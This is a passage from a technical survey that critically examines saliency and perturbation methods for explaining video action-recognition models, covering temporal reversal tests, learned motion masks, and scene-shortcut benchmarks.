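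READ leads at the temporal level on Kinetics-400 and COIN, except with the smallest VideoMamba. MambaLRP leads at the spatial level everywhere, and also at the temporal level on Something-Something V2, the dataset where timing matters most. Across all settings, including PRUNE, the two methods' average ranks are too close to show which is better. The comparison does not include Grad-CAM, and Layer-CAM's weak results don't show how well Grad-CAM would do.

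The experiments also showed a bias toward the first frame. VideoMamba scans the clip forwards and backwards, and in the backward scan the first frame comes immediately before the position from which the classifier takes its answer, so the signal from its tokens has decayed the least. On Something-Something V2, Layer-CAM scored the first frame highest in 89% of clips and MambaLRP did so in 36%, compared with about 6% expected by chance. READ stayed near chance there, at 7%, but reached 28% on Kinetics-400. The researchers also fed the model pure noise, which contains no action. MambaLRP's frame scores still fell steadily from the first frame to the last, while READ's showed no clear trend with the Something-Something V2 model.

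Trędowicz and colleagues treat this preference as an error in the maps, which may be only partly right. If the model retains the first frame best, a faithful map should give that frame some extra weight, but READ deliberately divides out part of that weight. On Something-Something V2, READ's temporal score was 0.174 without its corrections and 0.154 with them. Reducing the apparent bias may therefore have made the maps less faithful, but the corrections include other steps, so the result isn't conclusive.

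A more practical test kept only the highest-ranked frames and replaced the others with the clip's mean. The model classified these clips more accurately than clips with the same number of evenly spaced frames. READ and MambaLRP could raise accuracy on COIN above that of the full clip, so some frames had been causing errors.

### Agreement with boxes and gaze

Several of these studies also check whether a map's brightest point falls inside a box that annotators drew around the person or object. Like a comparison with recorded gaze, this check measures plausibility, because the box comes from people and is the same whichever model is tested.

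Gaya-Morey and colleagues describe a "cricket bowling" example from UCF-101 in which several methods mark the wicket as the most important region. The wicket lies outside the box around the bowler, so each of these maps counts as a miss, even though the wicket is a sensible cue and may well be what the network used. In their results, Video SOS is the best or joint best method at hitting the box on TANet and TPN, but among the worst at deletion. Uchiyama and colleagues say that a high score for locating the person performing the action is good only if the model has learned to use that person.

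A map can also score well against annotated boxes without any connection to the model, because camera operators tend to keep the action in the middle of the frame. On Something-Something V2, a map that is always brightest in the centre hits an annotated hand or object in 70% of frames, level with integrated gradients and ahead of Layer-CAM at 66%.

Overlap can test faithfulness when researchers build the task so that only one region determines the label. In the photograph pairs made by Yona and Greenfeld, a network can't do well without using the espresso, so a map that marks the baboon is suspect. Researchers could do the same for video by placing two clips side by side and taking the label from one. They would still have to examine individual errors carefully. The network trained on the photograph pairs was right only about 77% of the time, and a map that marks the baboon may correctly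 explain a wrong answer.

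## Time, order and motion in saliency maps

Picking up a plate and putting it down can consist of the same frames in opposite order. A heat map that highlights the hand and the plate fits either label because it doesn't show the direction in which the frames run.

Suppose a map scores the four quarters of a "put-down plate" clip 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.4, with the peak where the plate touches the worktop. If we play the clip backwards and compute a new map for whatever label the model now predicts, the scores could be 0.4, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. A model that recognises the reversed motion and switches to "pick-up plate" could produce this pair of maps, but so could a model that ignores order and predicts "put-down plate" both times. To tell these models apart, we have to check how the prediction changes when the clip is reversed.

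### What reversing a clip can show

Reversal alters a video less than blurring or grey patches do, because every frame stays intact and keeps its neighbours. But it does not suit every action. In *Retro-Actions*, Price and Damen (2019) sorted the 174 classes of Something-Something V2 by what happens to them in reverse. In 34 classes the action keeps its label, and in 32 it takes the label of another class. Another 28 become believable actions that the dataset has no label for, such as taking something from underneath something. The other 80 look unnatural, as when a dropped object rises from the floor.

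To check the first two groups, Price and Damen showed crowd workers a real clip and a reversed one and asked which was the better example of a label. The workers had no clear preference in 64 of the 66 classes. If a model fails on these reversed clips, strange-looking footage is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

If a model still predicts "put-down" when a put-down clip is reversed, its label doesn't depend on the clip's direction. If it predicts "pick-up", it has used the order of the frames. Any other label may only mean that the reversal disrupted the prediction. Price and Damen tested a network that samples eight frames and relates them in order, and it tended to give reversed clips the label of the opposite action. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses similar action pairs, including picking up and putting down, to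 build tasks for video language models.

*DisMo* (2025) reverses clips to study the internal states of V-JEPA, a video model that learns without action labels. In a two-dimensional plot, the states for forward and reversed clips overlapped, even for irreversible actions such as diving into a pool. *DisMo* interprets this as a bias towards appearance, but a two-dimensional plot can hide differences that exist in the model's full internal states.

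### Content or change in a bright frame

A frame that a map marks as important may matter for what it shows or for how it differs from the frames around it. The frame where the plate touches the worktop shows a hand, a plate and a surface together, which might be enough for the model to predict "put-down". The downward movement also stops at that point. Different changes to the clip remove different parts of this evidence.

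| Change to the clip | What remains | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the bright frame throughout | The content of that frame | All movement, and the content of other frames |
| Replace the bright frame with its neighbour | The other frames and most of the movement | The frame's own content and its difference from its neighbours |
| Shuffle the frames | The content of every frame | The order and the smooth movement |
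| Reverse the clip | The content of every frame and the smooth movement | The original direction |

If the model's confidence does not fall after the first edit, the frame's content is sufficient. Replacing only the bright frame is harder to interpret, because a fall in confidence could come from losing either the frame's content or the change between frames. Shuffling is better suited to whole datasets. Price and Damen cite an earlier test in which shuffling left accuracy unchanged on UCF-101 but clearly lowered it on Something-Something.

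Some researchers have tried to separate spatial relevance from motion relevance within the map itself. *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions* (2019) turns each frame into a freeze-frame clip and computes a map for it. The clip contains no movement, so its map should show only spatial relevance. The method then subtracts this map from the original and treats the remainder as relevance due to motion. If a region scores 0.8 in the real clip and 0.6 in the frozen one, its motion relevance is 0.2.

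One weakness of the subtraction is that it can give a negative result. If the frozen region scores 0.9 instead, the remainder is −0.1, and it is hard to say what negative motion relevance would mean. Hiley, Preece and colleagues (2020) raise this objection in *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models*. They add that the model was not trained on frozen clips of this kind, and that the method needs more computation as the number of frames grows.

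The selective relevance method measures how sharply the saliency map changes from one frame to the next at each point and keeps only the points where the change exceeds a threshold. It needs no extra runs of the model. The evaluation used C3D on 1,010 videos from UCF-101 and measured how many of the marked points lay where optical flow showed movement.

| Method | Marked points that lie on movement | After selective relevance |
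|---|---|---|
| Deep Taylor decomposition | 27.8% | 41.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 28.2% | 36.1% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 42.9% | 45.8% |
| Guided backpropagation | 47.5% | not reported |

Hiley and colleagues say that their filter does little for Grad-CAM, whose maps hardly change over time, probably because software stretches them from a coarse grid. For the other maps, it removes still background. But whether a map changes over time doesn't show whether the model uses motion. A map can change because a hand covers a plate that the model recognises by its shape, and it can stay constant where a steady scrubbing motion matters throughout. The check against optical flow doesn't show this either, since it only measures whether the marked things move. Guided backpropagation has the best score in the table, although its maps barely change when the network's weights are randomised.

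### A 3D network and a recurrent network on reversed clips

An early study by Mänttäri and colleagues used reversal, freezing and Grad-CAM to compare how two models process time. I3D's filters combine frames from before and after each point in the video. The other model, a convolutional LSTM, processes one frame at a time and updates a grid of memory values, so its state at any frame contains information only from that frame and earlier ones.

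The researchers trained both models from scratch, without weights pretrained on still images or Kinetics, so that the results would reflect the dataset being tested. They used 16 frames spread over each Something-Something clip and 32 frames per clip for KTH Actions, a small dataset in which 25 people box, wave, clap, walk, jog and run against plain backgrounds. They then reversed every validation clip and measured the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's clips that the model finds with how often it is right when it names that class.

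| Model | Something-Something, forward / reversed | KTH, forward / reversed |
|---|---|---|
| I3D | 0.43 / 0.09 | 0.86 / 0.80 |
| Convolutional LSTM | 0.23 / 0.05 | 0.84 / 0.78 |

Both models lose most of their score on Something-Something. A rough calculation using Price and Damen's sorting of the classes suggests that models that follow the order of the frames would lose about this much. Only 34 of the 174 classes keep their label when the video is reversed. If I3D did as well as usual on those and failed on all the others, its score would be about 0.43 × 34/174 = 0.08, and the LSTM's would be about 0.04. But confusion could produce a similar fall, and the scores alone don't show how often the models switched to the opposite action.

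The small fall on KTH is easier to misread, because reversal tests whether the direction of movement matters and can't show that a model ignores movement. Mänttäri and colleagues think the KTH classes probably have distinct spatial features, so the models can recognise them without relying on direction. But a model that relied entirely on hand movement could also label a reversed clap correctly, because the reversed action is still clapping.

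### Learned freeze and reverse masks

Reversing a whole clip doesn't reveal which moments the model relies on. Mänttäri and colleagues therefore searched for the frames whose disturbance lowered the model's confidence most. Each frame *t* has a mask value *m<sub>t</sub>* between 0 and 1, and freezing replaces the frame *x<sub>t</sub>* with

*x′<sub>t</sub>* = (1 − *m<sub>t</sub>*) *x<sub>t</sub>* + *m<sub>t</sub>* *x′<sub>t−1</sub>*.

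A value of 1 copies the previous frame, so a mask over frames 4 to 6 turns all three into copies of frame 3. The search starts with a mask in the middle of the clip and adjusts it over 300 steps to minimise

λ<sub>1</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> *m<sub>t</sub>* + λ<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> |*m<sub>t+1</sub>* − *m<sub>t</sub>*|<sup>3</sup> + *p<sub>c</sub>*(*x′*),

where λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> set the strength of the penalties and *p<sub>c</sub>* is the model's confidence in the class. The first term discourages long masks and the second discourages scattered ones. The alternative disturbance plays each masked stretch backwards, so frames 4, 5 and 6 become 6, 5 and 4.

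The Grad-CAM maps come from the altered I3D, which keeps eight time steps per clip instead of two. Reducing the stride, or step size, of the first convolution and the second pooling layer from two to one along the time axis produces the extra steps.

The comparison covers 1,575 validation clips from 11 Something-Something classes on which the two models performed fairly similarly. I3D's F1 scores on these classes range from 0.94 for "turning the camera left while filming something" to 0.10 for "burying something in something".

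| Average over 1,575 clips | I3D | Convolutional LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Bright Grad-CAM patches per frame | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Distance of a patch from the centre of the frame | 54.4 pixels | 96.8 pixels |
| Frames in the mask, out of 16 | 6.2 | 9.9 |
| Confidence lost by freezing minus confidence lost by reversing | 0.20 | 0.08 |

I3D's maps tend to show one patch near the centre, while the LSTM's show several smaller ones on hands, objects and surfaces. I3D's patch often appears before the action starts, whereas the LSTM's map typically shows little until then. A cell early in I3D's grid can draw on later frames, but the LSTM's state can't. I3D's early patch may therefore be caused by a movement that a viewer hasn't seen yet, so it doesn't show that I3D relies less on movement.

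Mänttäri and colleagues infer from the shorter masks that I3D responds to brief, specific events. In a clip of two objects passing each other, I3D's mask covers only the frames in which they first pass, and freezing those frames lowers the model's confidence from 0.999 to 0.002. But part of the difference in mask length may come from the search used to find the masks. With the same number of steps, the search usually reached a better result for I3D, and the penalty on length often stopped the LSTM's mask before the confidence had fallen far.

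The last row of the table suggests that I3D depends less on order than the LSTM does, relative to its dependence on movement. Mänttäri and colleagues also report the ratio of the two losses, which is 8.4 for I3D and 2.6 for the LSTM. The ratio is unstable because its denominator is very small for some clips. When they relaxed the rule for excluding such clips, I3D's average rose to 215, so the difference in the table is the better measure.

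Even this difference is weak evidence about direction. If we reverse frames 4 to 6 of a put-down clip, the plate jumps down, rises slightly and jumps down again, but it still starts in the air and ends on the worktop. A model that compares the beginning with the end would correctly keep its answer. In a clip of two objects moving apart, reversing the masked frames lowered I3D's confidence from 0.994 to 0.856, which is compatible with this strategy.

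In a KTH clip of a person clapping, I3D's confidence stays at 0.999 when the selected frames run backwards but falls to 0.026 when they freeze, so I3D uses the movement in that clip but not its direction. The LSTM's confidence stays above 0.99 in both cases, so it probably recognises the pose or gets enough movement from the remaining frames.

### Separate masks for appearance and motion

Vasu and colleagues search for two masks together. The appearance mask has a value for every pixel in every frame, and everything outside it is blurred. The motion mask has one value per frame. Each frame with a value below 0.5 is replaced by a copy of the nearest frame with a value above 0.5, with the blur already applied.

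In one EGTEA Gaze+ clip that the model labels "pour water", the motion mask keeps frames 3 and 6 of eight, numbered from 0, so the model receives the sequence 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6, 6, 6. Vasu and colleagues argue that copying frames removes movement completely while preserving appearance, whereas blending frames leaves ghost images and shuffling them creates movements that never happened. But copying removes movement only within each run of copies. The clip still jumps from frame 3 to frame 6, and the order of those two frames could be enough to tell pouring from its reverse.

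Copying one frame over another can remove appearance as well as motion. If a plate is visible only in frame 5, replacing that frame with frame 4 removes the plate from the clip. The search may then keep frame 5 because it shows the plate, even though the mask is called a "motion" mask. The prediction depends on each frame in this mask, either for its content or for its difference from the other frames.

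The search rewards high confidence in the original noun and verb and penalises large masks. The noun output is meant to guide the appearance mask, and the verb output the motion mask. STEP and Extremal Perturbation push their masks towards a fixed size, but this method penalises a mask only when it exceeds its size budget, so a clip with little relevant evidence can have a small mask. Another penalty discourages the appearance mask from marking pixels in frames that the motion mask has removed, because the model never receives those pixels.

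Models for Something-Something have no separate noun and verb outputs, so Vasu and colleagues add a term that rewards the motion mask for resembling the amount of optical flow in each frame:

*L*<sub>flow</sub> = 1 − cos(*M<sub>m</sub>*, *φ*),

where *M<sub>m</sub>* is the motion mask and *φ* lists the flow per frame. The cosine is 1 when the two have the same pattern over time. This builds part of the answer into the explanation, because a frame with a lot of movement starts with an advantage whether or not the model uses it. In a test on 50 clips, the correlation between mask and flow was 0.37 with this term and −0.21 without it. Left to itself, the search slightly preferred frames with less movement.

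### How the two masks perform

Vasu and colleagues evaluate the masks separately. They blur or restore pixels while recording the model's confidence in the noun, and freeze or unfreeze frames while recording its confidence in the verb. The results below are for TSM on the EPIC-Kitchens-55 dataset. TSM is an image network that exchanges some of its channels between neighbouring frames. Two of the rows show the older methods with a motion mask added, and the unified mask comes from the new search without separating appearance from motion.

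| Method | Deletion AUC, appearance / motion (lower is better) | Insertion AUC, appearance / motion (higher is better) | Pixels / frames kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two masks | 0.10 / 0.21 | 0.44 / 0.66 | 10.3% / 24.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.18 / none | 0.41 / none | 50.4% / all |
| Extremal Perturbation with motion mask | 0.15 / 0.50 | 0.40 / 0.53 | 50.0% / 61.5% |
| STEP | 0.23 / none | 0.57 / none | 66.1% / all |
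| STEP with motion mask | 0.20 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.70 | 70.2% / 89.8% |
| Unified mask | 0.22 / none | 0.59 / none | 21.1% / all |

The two masks have the lowest deletion scores, by a wide margin for motion, and keep far fewer pixels than the older methods. However, the test freezes frames the same way the search does, which may favour the search's own masks. The masks also take 500 optimisation steps and 11.7 seconds per clip, while Grad-CAM takes a fraction of that time. Vasu and colleagues criticise Grad-CAM for merging space and time but leave it out of the main comparison, so we don't know how much the masks improve on it.

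Insertion gives a different ranking, and Vasu and colleagues offer a proof that it favours large masks. Let a small mask cover a share *a*<sub>1</sub> of the clip and a larger one a share *a*<sub>2</sub>, with both ranking their common points in the same order. The two insertion curves are identical up to *a*<sub>1</sub>. After that, the proof assumes that the small mask's curve stays flat until the whole clip is back, while the larger mask's curve rises with a slope of at least *σ* until *a*<sub>2</sub>. The gap between the curves then contains a triangle, so

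AUC<sub>2</sub> − AUC<sub>1</sub> ≥ ½ *σ* (*a*<sub>2</sub> − *a*<sub>1</sub>)².

If the masks cover 10% and 50% of the clip and *σ* is 0.5, the larger mask gains at least 0.04.

The proof's assumptions are hard to reconcile. The proof treats the small mask as having captured everything useful, but if restoring the larger mask's extra points raises the model's confidence, the small mask has left out evidence. In that case, the larger mask may deserve its better score. The table also doesn't show that insertion scores simply rise with mask size. Extremal Perturbation keeps about five times as many pixels as the new appearance mask but has a slightly lower insertion score.

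Vasu and colleagues also tested the claim without these assumptions. They built artificial masks with a fixed share of points from a gradient ranking and the rest chosen at random, and enlarged them from 5% to 60% of the clip. With 90% of the points from the ranking, insertion rose from 0.314 to 0.505 and deletion improved from 0.242 to 0.218. Size therefore affects both metrics, but insertion more. The 60% masks also contain twelve times as many highly ranked points as the 5% masks, so some of the rise in insertion reflects added evidence.

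A low deletion score doesn't on its own make an explanation good either, as Vasu and colleagues warn. When they weakened the penalty that links the two masks, motion deletion on Something-Something fell to an excellent 0.026, but the motion mask had collapsed and its insertion score was only 0.042.

The method does worst on the dataset where order matters most. With TSM on Something-Something V2, keeping only the frames in the motion mask preserved the original prediction in 13% of clips, compared with 98% on EPIC-Kitchens. The mask kept about two of the eight frames. Disturbing those frames often changed the prediction, but they weren't enough by themselves to preserve it. A "picking up" label may depend on several positions of the hand in sequence. The 13% figure also seems sensitive to the choice of clips or settings, because the smaller test of optical flow gave 46.5% with the same weight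 on the flow term. In that test, the mask kept two thirds of the frames.

The noun and verb outputs also affect each other's masks, so we can't treat the motion mask as an explanation of the verb alone. Vasu and colleagues measured the gradients on 200 EGTEA clips at the end of the search. In the median clip, the verb's gradient on the appearance mask was 0.85 times as large as the noun's, and the noun's gradient on the motion mask was 1.23 times as large as the verb's. These ratios may overstate the effect earlier in the search, because the gradient from the output each mask is meant to explain shrinks once the model is confident. Separate supervision does help somewhat. When the researchers replaced it with one combined objective on 50 clips, motion deletion worsened from 0.234 to 0.285.

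### When "wash" needs almost no frames

The two masks may be more useful for finding suspicious classes than for explaining single clips. Vasu and colleagues grouped 200 EGTEA clips by predicted verb and looked for verbs with high confidence but few frames in the motion mask. "Wash" ranked first, with about 90% confidence and an average of only 0.8 of 8 frames in the mask. They suggest that the model recognises washing largely from the sink or running water rather than from hand movement.

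This average comes from only five clips, with four frames kept in total, so at least one clip had no frame above the threshold. For such a clip, the copying rule has no selected frame to copy from. The published formula replaces each frame with the neighbour that has the best combination of closeness and mask value, and different frames may get different neighbours. The resulting clip may therefore still contain movement, so a mask with no frames doesn't prove that the model doesn't need movement.

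Vasu and colleagues treat the case as a hypothesis and describe how to test it. One test would be to fill the whole clip with the frame that the appearance mask marks most strongly and check whether the model stays confident in "wash". Another would be to keep the sink and the hands in view but change their movement. The first test would be just as useful for "close", which kept five frames over three clips. At least one of those clips therefore kept no more than one frame, and a single frame can't show whether a door is closing or opening.

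### Explaining where an action begins and ends

A classifier outputs an action label without start or end times, so a bright moment in its map needn't mark when the action starts or ends. *What Places an Action Boundary?* (Lan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors that predict these times in long videos. The detectors receive a sequence of feature vectors, each summarising a short stretch of video, so an explanation of their output can highlight moments in time but not regions of a frame.

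Neighbouring stretches of video often contain the same evidence, so Lan and colleagues first replace the feature vector at every time step with an average one, then restore the real vectors in 32 random orders. A step's importance is its average effect on the output across these orders, which restore it sometimes before its neighbours and sometimes after. They compute separate maps for the class score, the start time and the end time. In the start and end maps, a positive value means that the step moves the boundary later, and a negative value means earlier.

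To test the maps, the researchers replaced the features just inside or just outside a predicted boundary with background from another video. They used two detectors and two datasets, with roughly 200 to 270 correctly located actions in each main comparison. The class map predicted reasonably well which replacements would change the class score most, with rank correlations between 0.46 and 0.75. It did not predict how far the boundary would move, with correlations between −0.27 and 0.07. The boundary maps predicted this better, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.53.

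In a kitchen video, a class map might peak while the hand lowers the plate, even though the detector uses the hand letting go to locate the end of the action. Explaining why the detector chose that moment requires a map for the end time. Lan and colleagues examined only detections with nearly correct times, so their results don't explain why detectors sometimes misplace a boundary with high confidence.

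## What people conclude from the maps about scene and object shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the dataset without being the action. Researchers often look for shortcuts in heat maps, because a bright background seems to indicate one. Saha and colleagues show two Grad-CAM maps for "playing tennis", both from a Video Swin model trained on Kinetics-400. One is bright on the moving rackets, while the other is bright on the court and dark on the players.

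Saha and colleagues call the first map correct and present the second as a limitation of Grad-CAM, but they tested neither interpretation. If the model did recognise tennis by the court, the second map is faithful and the flaw is in the model.

### Three readings of the tennis court

The simplest reading is that the model uses the court to recognize tennis. Most tennis clips show a court and few other clips do, so a model could get the label right without using information about the players.

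The evidence may instead come from the players, with the map showing it in the wrong place. Video Swin's tokens exchange information before the last layer, so a bright token on the court may carry information about a player's swing.

The third possibility is that the grid is too coarse. Each cell of Video Swin's last grid covers 32 by 32 pixels of the frame, and in a wide shot a player may be smaller than that. The enlarged map peaks at the centre of the cell, which can be up to 16 pixels from the player both horizontally and vertically. This could explain a bright patch just beside a player, but it is unlikely to explain a bright court with both players dark.

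Editing the clip separates the first reading from the other two.

| Edit | Class score if the model uses the court | Class score if it uses the players |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the court, keep the players | Falls | Changes little |
| Remove the players, fill the gaps with court | Changes little | Falls |
| Replace the court with a different tennis court | Changes little | Changes little |

The third edit is a control that leaves the same cut edges around the players as the first. If the score falls after this edit too, the editing itself is disturbing the model. If the score falls after each of the first two edits but not after the control, the model needs both the court and the players. These deletion tests remove parts of the clip based on what they show rather than how the map ranks them, so a bad map can't affect the results.

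We could tell the second reading from the third by enlarging the picture until each player fills several cells and recomputing the map. An error caused by the grid should then shrink, and the bright area should move onto the players. If it stays on the court while the edits still point to the players, the court tokens probably carry information about the players. The tests also need a random sample of tennis clips, not just this one.

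### What happens when the background changes

Several teams have made similar edits to thousands of other clips, though nobody seems to have made these edits to the tennis clip. In *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) cut the people out of test clips and pasted them onto photographs of places, computer-generated paintings or wavy stripes. They call this benchmark SCUBA. A companion benchmark, SCUFO, also removes the movement by repeating one random frame of each SCUBA clip. A model can succeed on SCUFO only by using how the people look and what they wear or hold.

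The table gives accuracy on Kinetics-400 for TSM and for Swin-T, the smallest version of Video Swin. FAME and StillMix are training methods meant to reduce a model's reliance on static cues. FAME swaps the backgrounds of training clips. StillMix takes a still frame that suggests the action in another video and blends it into a training clip, but keeps the clip's own label, so the model learns not to rely on such frames.

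| Model | Original clips | New background (SCUBA) | Still frame, new background (SCUFO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSM | 71.1% | 37.4% | 17.2% |
| TSM with StillMix | 71.3% | 40.5% | 5.2% |
| Swin-T | 74.0% | 41.7% | 18.2% |
| Swin-T with FAME | 73.8% | 48.8% | 21.3% |
| Swin-T with StillMix | 73.9% | 44.1% | 5.5% |

Swin-T's accuracy falls by about 32 percentage points when the background changes. Crowd workers could still see the labelled action in 85% of the Kinetics clips after the people were pasted onto new backgrounds. But the workers only had to confirm a label, whereas the model had to choose among 400. Cut-out people in front of wavy stripes may also lower the accuracy of a model that never relied on the original scene, so part of the drop could come from how strange the clips look.

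That objection doesn't work for SCUFO, because strange footage should lower accuracy, and Swin-T's is surprisingly high given that guessing would yield 0.25%. Li and colleagues also counted the clips that a model gets right with movement and wrong without it, which were 25.9% for Swin-T. The remaining 15.8 points of its SCUBA accuracy, more than a third of its successes, came from clips where one still frame was enough.

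In the tennis map that looked right, the bright racket may mean that the model responds to the swing. It may equally mean that the model responds to a racket in somebody's hand, which is as much a shortcut as responding to the court. FAME's results suggest that one kind of shortcut can replace the other, because FAME improved accuracy on new backgrounds but also made the model slightly more successful on still frames. Within each network, all five rows have nearly the same accuracy on the original clips, so ordinary testing would not reveal either kind of shortcut.

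The fall is steeper on UCF-101, from 94.6% to 25.6% for TSM, and even this may understate the problem. *ALBAR* (2025) points out that the UCF-101 version of SCUBA cuts people out with rectangular boxes, which include some of the original background, so a model that relies on the background can still use it. *ALBAR* provides a corrected version with outlines that fit the person, each checked by hand.

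In 2019, Choi and colleagues introduced SDN, a training method meant to remove scene bias. It discourages a network from encoding the scene and from recognising an action when the actors are masked out. In Li and colleagues' comparison, SDN barely changed Swin-T's accuracy on SCUBA (42.3%, against 41.7% without it). Li and colleagues trained each Kinetics model only once, so a difference this small is not evidence that SDN helps.

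Kowal and colleagues (2022) instead compared the networks' internal responses to different types of video, using mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one quantity from another. If a unit responds similarly to two clips that share their scenery and objects but not their movement, they take it to carry static information. As Li and colleagues note, this measurement covers the whole frame, so it can't show whether the static cue is the court or the racket. A unit can also carry information that the classifier never uses.

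The most recent measurements, in *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025), include models from 2025. The paper uses clips in which a person doing one action appears against the background of another, such as somebody eating ice cream on a basketball court. It also uses Mimetics, a set of mimed actions without the usual setting. In the results below, every model chose from five labels. For the swapped-background clips, these were the person's action, the background's action and three random ones.

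| Model | Names the person's action | Names the background's action | Accuracy on mimed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only (3D network) | 35.8% | 55.4% | 57.6% |
| CLIP (one frame) | 29.3% | 53.7% | 46.8% |
| SigLIP2 (one frame) | 25.5% | 58.9% | 49.0% |
| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | 40.3% | 48.8% | 62.8% |
| InternVL3, 78 billion parameters | 45.7% | 48.4% | 66.6% |

Every model predicts the background's action more often than the person's. CLIP and SigLIP2, which match images with text, received only the middle frame, so they had no movement to use. InternVL3, a language model that accepts video, comes closest to an even split. Zhou and colleagues found that with more frames it predicted the person's action more often and the background's less often. A larger version also predicted the person's action more often, but predicted the background's about as often as before. We can't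 infer from these results how the much stronger models of 2026 would do.

The five-label format makes predictions look more neatly divided between the person's action and the background's than they are. When Slow-Only had to choose among all 400 Kinetics classes, it predicted the person's action in 11.7% of clips and the background's in 26.2%. It predicted neither in the other 62%, so the swapped clips often disrupted recognition without steering the model to the background's action. The second measure, "swap background error", is also defined in two ways. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) describes it as a share of the model's mistakes, whereas Zhou and colleagues calculate it as a share of all clips. For the larger InternVL3, these errors make up 48.4% of all clips and 89% of its mistakes.

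CLIP names the background's class far more often for some backgrounds than for others. It did so in 89% of clips with the background of "presenting weather forecast" and in none with the background of "playing clarinet". People play the clarinet in many kinds of places, but a weather map rarely appears behind anyone except a forecaster. A tennis court is more like the weather map, since it is usually the setting for one activity. This similarity and the results for Swin-T make the first reading of Saha and colleagues' map quite likely, though neither the CLIP nor the Swin-T results come from their clip.

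The scene can help a model recognize an action, although it can mislead the model when the action doesn't match the setting. Zhou and colleagues trained Slow-Only on clips from a 50-class subset of Kinetics that showed only the cut-out person. It named the background's action in 2.1% of swapped clips, down from 23.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary clips fell from 49.9% to 23.5%.

### Maps as evidence in recent papers

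Researchers who propose a new model often include heat maps to show that it attends to the right things. In *A Renaissance of Explicit Motion Information Mining from Transformers for Action Recognition*, Zhuang, Bai and colleagues (2025) changed some attention layers to compare each token only with nearby tokens in the next frame. The pattern of similarities indicates where the token's content has moved, and the model keeps it as a feature. They illustrate the effect with Grad-CAM maps for two clips from the first version of Something-Something. The new model's maps are mostly dark in the opening frames, where nothing moves, and later bright on the moving objects. The older model's maps are bright over large areas from the start.

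Zhuang and colleagues say that this makes their model's sensitivity to motion clear. But they selected two clips that the new model gets right and the old one gets wrong. Their maps highlight what contributed to each model's final prediction, so the two maps for a clip apparently explain different labels. Some of the contrast may come from the labels rather than from how the models process motion. Bright opening frames also aren't necessarily an error, because a model needs to know where an object started to tell whether it moved left or right.

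A fair comparison would draw clips at random, include those that only the old model gets right, and compute both maps for the same class. Someone who doesn't know which model produced each map could then score how much of it lies on moving objects. Those scores would describe only the maps, so to test whether the new model relies more on motion, the researchers could freeze or shuffle the frames and see whether its accuracy falls further than the old model's.

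The accuracy figures are better evidence than the maps. The new layers raised accuracy on this dataset from 57.1% to 58.8%, and removing the motion feature lowered it to 58.1%. The feature therefore adds 0.7 points, a much smaller effect than the maps suggest.

The second case concerns a model that helps people annotate surveillance footage by proposing boundaries between events. In an appendix to *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025) overlay the class token's attention on four clips to verify that the model focuses on relevant actions. They report that it tracks people attacking a rubbish bin and follows a stolen motorcycle.

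The model's design rules out most of this interpretation. It encodes each frame separately and averages the results, so the attention in one frame can't depend on any other frame. A bright motorcycle in every picture shows that the model attends to motorcycles, whether they are moving or parked. The average is also the same if the clip runs backwards. The overlays may well show that the class token attends to people and vehicles, but they can't show that it tracks movement.

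The figure includes a comparison row for a standard image transformer, labelled ViT-B/32, above the row for the trained model. But the best version of the trained model uses smaller patches, so if that is the version shown, its maps would look sharper even without any training on video. Gutiérrez and colleagues don't say how they chose the four clips, and they didn't alter them to test how the model responds.

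The worrying shortcut for an annotation tool is relying on the scene. Gutiérrez and colleagues mention that models for this kind of footage tend to exploit the background. A model that groups frames by location would propose neat segments whenever the camera cuts to a new place, but it would miss a theft that begins while the camera stays on the same car park. Removing the motorcycle from a random sample of frames, and removing an equally large piece of background as a control, would show which affects the model's output more. The paper's main result is that 72% of the volunteers worked faster with the proposed segments, with a median saving of 35%, and this doesn't depend on the overlays.

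### Suspected and unsuspected shortcuts

The best argument for heat maps is that they are quick to make. Grad-CAM takes a fraction of a second per clip, whereas swapping a background requires an accurate outline of the person in every frame and usually some checking by hand. A quick method that is often wrong can still be worth using if it helps us choose what to test with the slower one. The tennis court and the "wash" class are good examples. In the latter, the masks led people to suspect that a sink was enough. In a well-known case with photographs, explanations from LIME marked the snow behind wolves, and the classifier did rely on it. People looking through a model's maps will also notice if a channel logo is highlighted in clip after clip.

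All these cases involve a cue that a person can see and recognise as suspicious. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations also help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They trained models on still images (X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs) after planting a shortcut in the training data of one class. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

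To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, the researchers added the planted cue to images that the model did not already assign to the cue's class and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. Models that switched more than 85% of the time counted as shortcut models, and those that switched less than 10% of the time for every planted cue and class counted as normal. This test is essentially the background swap again, and it let the researchers judge the explanations against what they knew about each model.

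The heat maps, all from gradient methods, marked the tag and the stripes reasonably well in images that contained them. They did worse with the blur, which has a location but is not a recognisable object. On images without the planted cue, the maps of shortcut models and normal models looked too similar to tell apart reliably, so someone checking a model on clean images would have little reason to suspect a shortcut. The maps also marked the cue in models that did not use it.

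Adebayo and colleagues then gave explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, and asked how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Only some had been told about possible shortcuts. TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity to a concept the user supplies, was the only method that helped people detect the faulty models, and it helped only when they had been warned and the cue was visible. The heat maps, which came from SmoothGrad, made no reliable difference even to people who had been warned.

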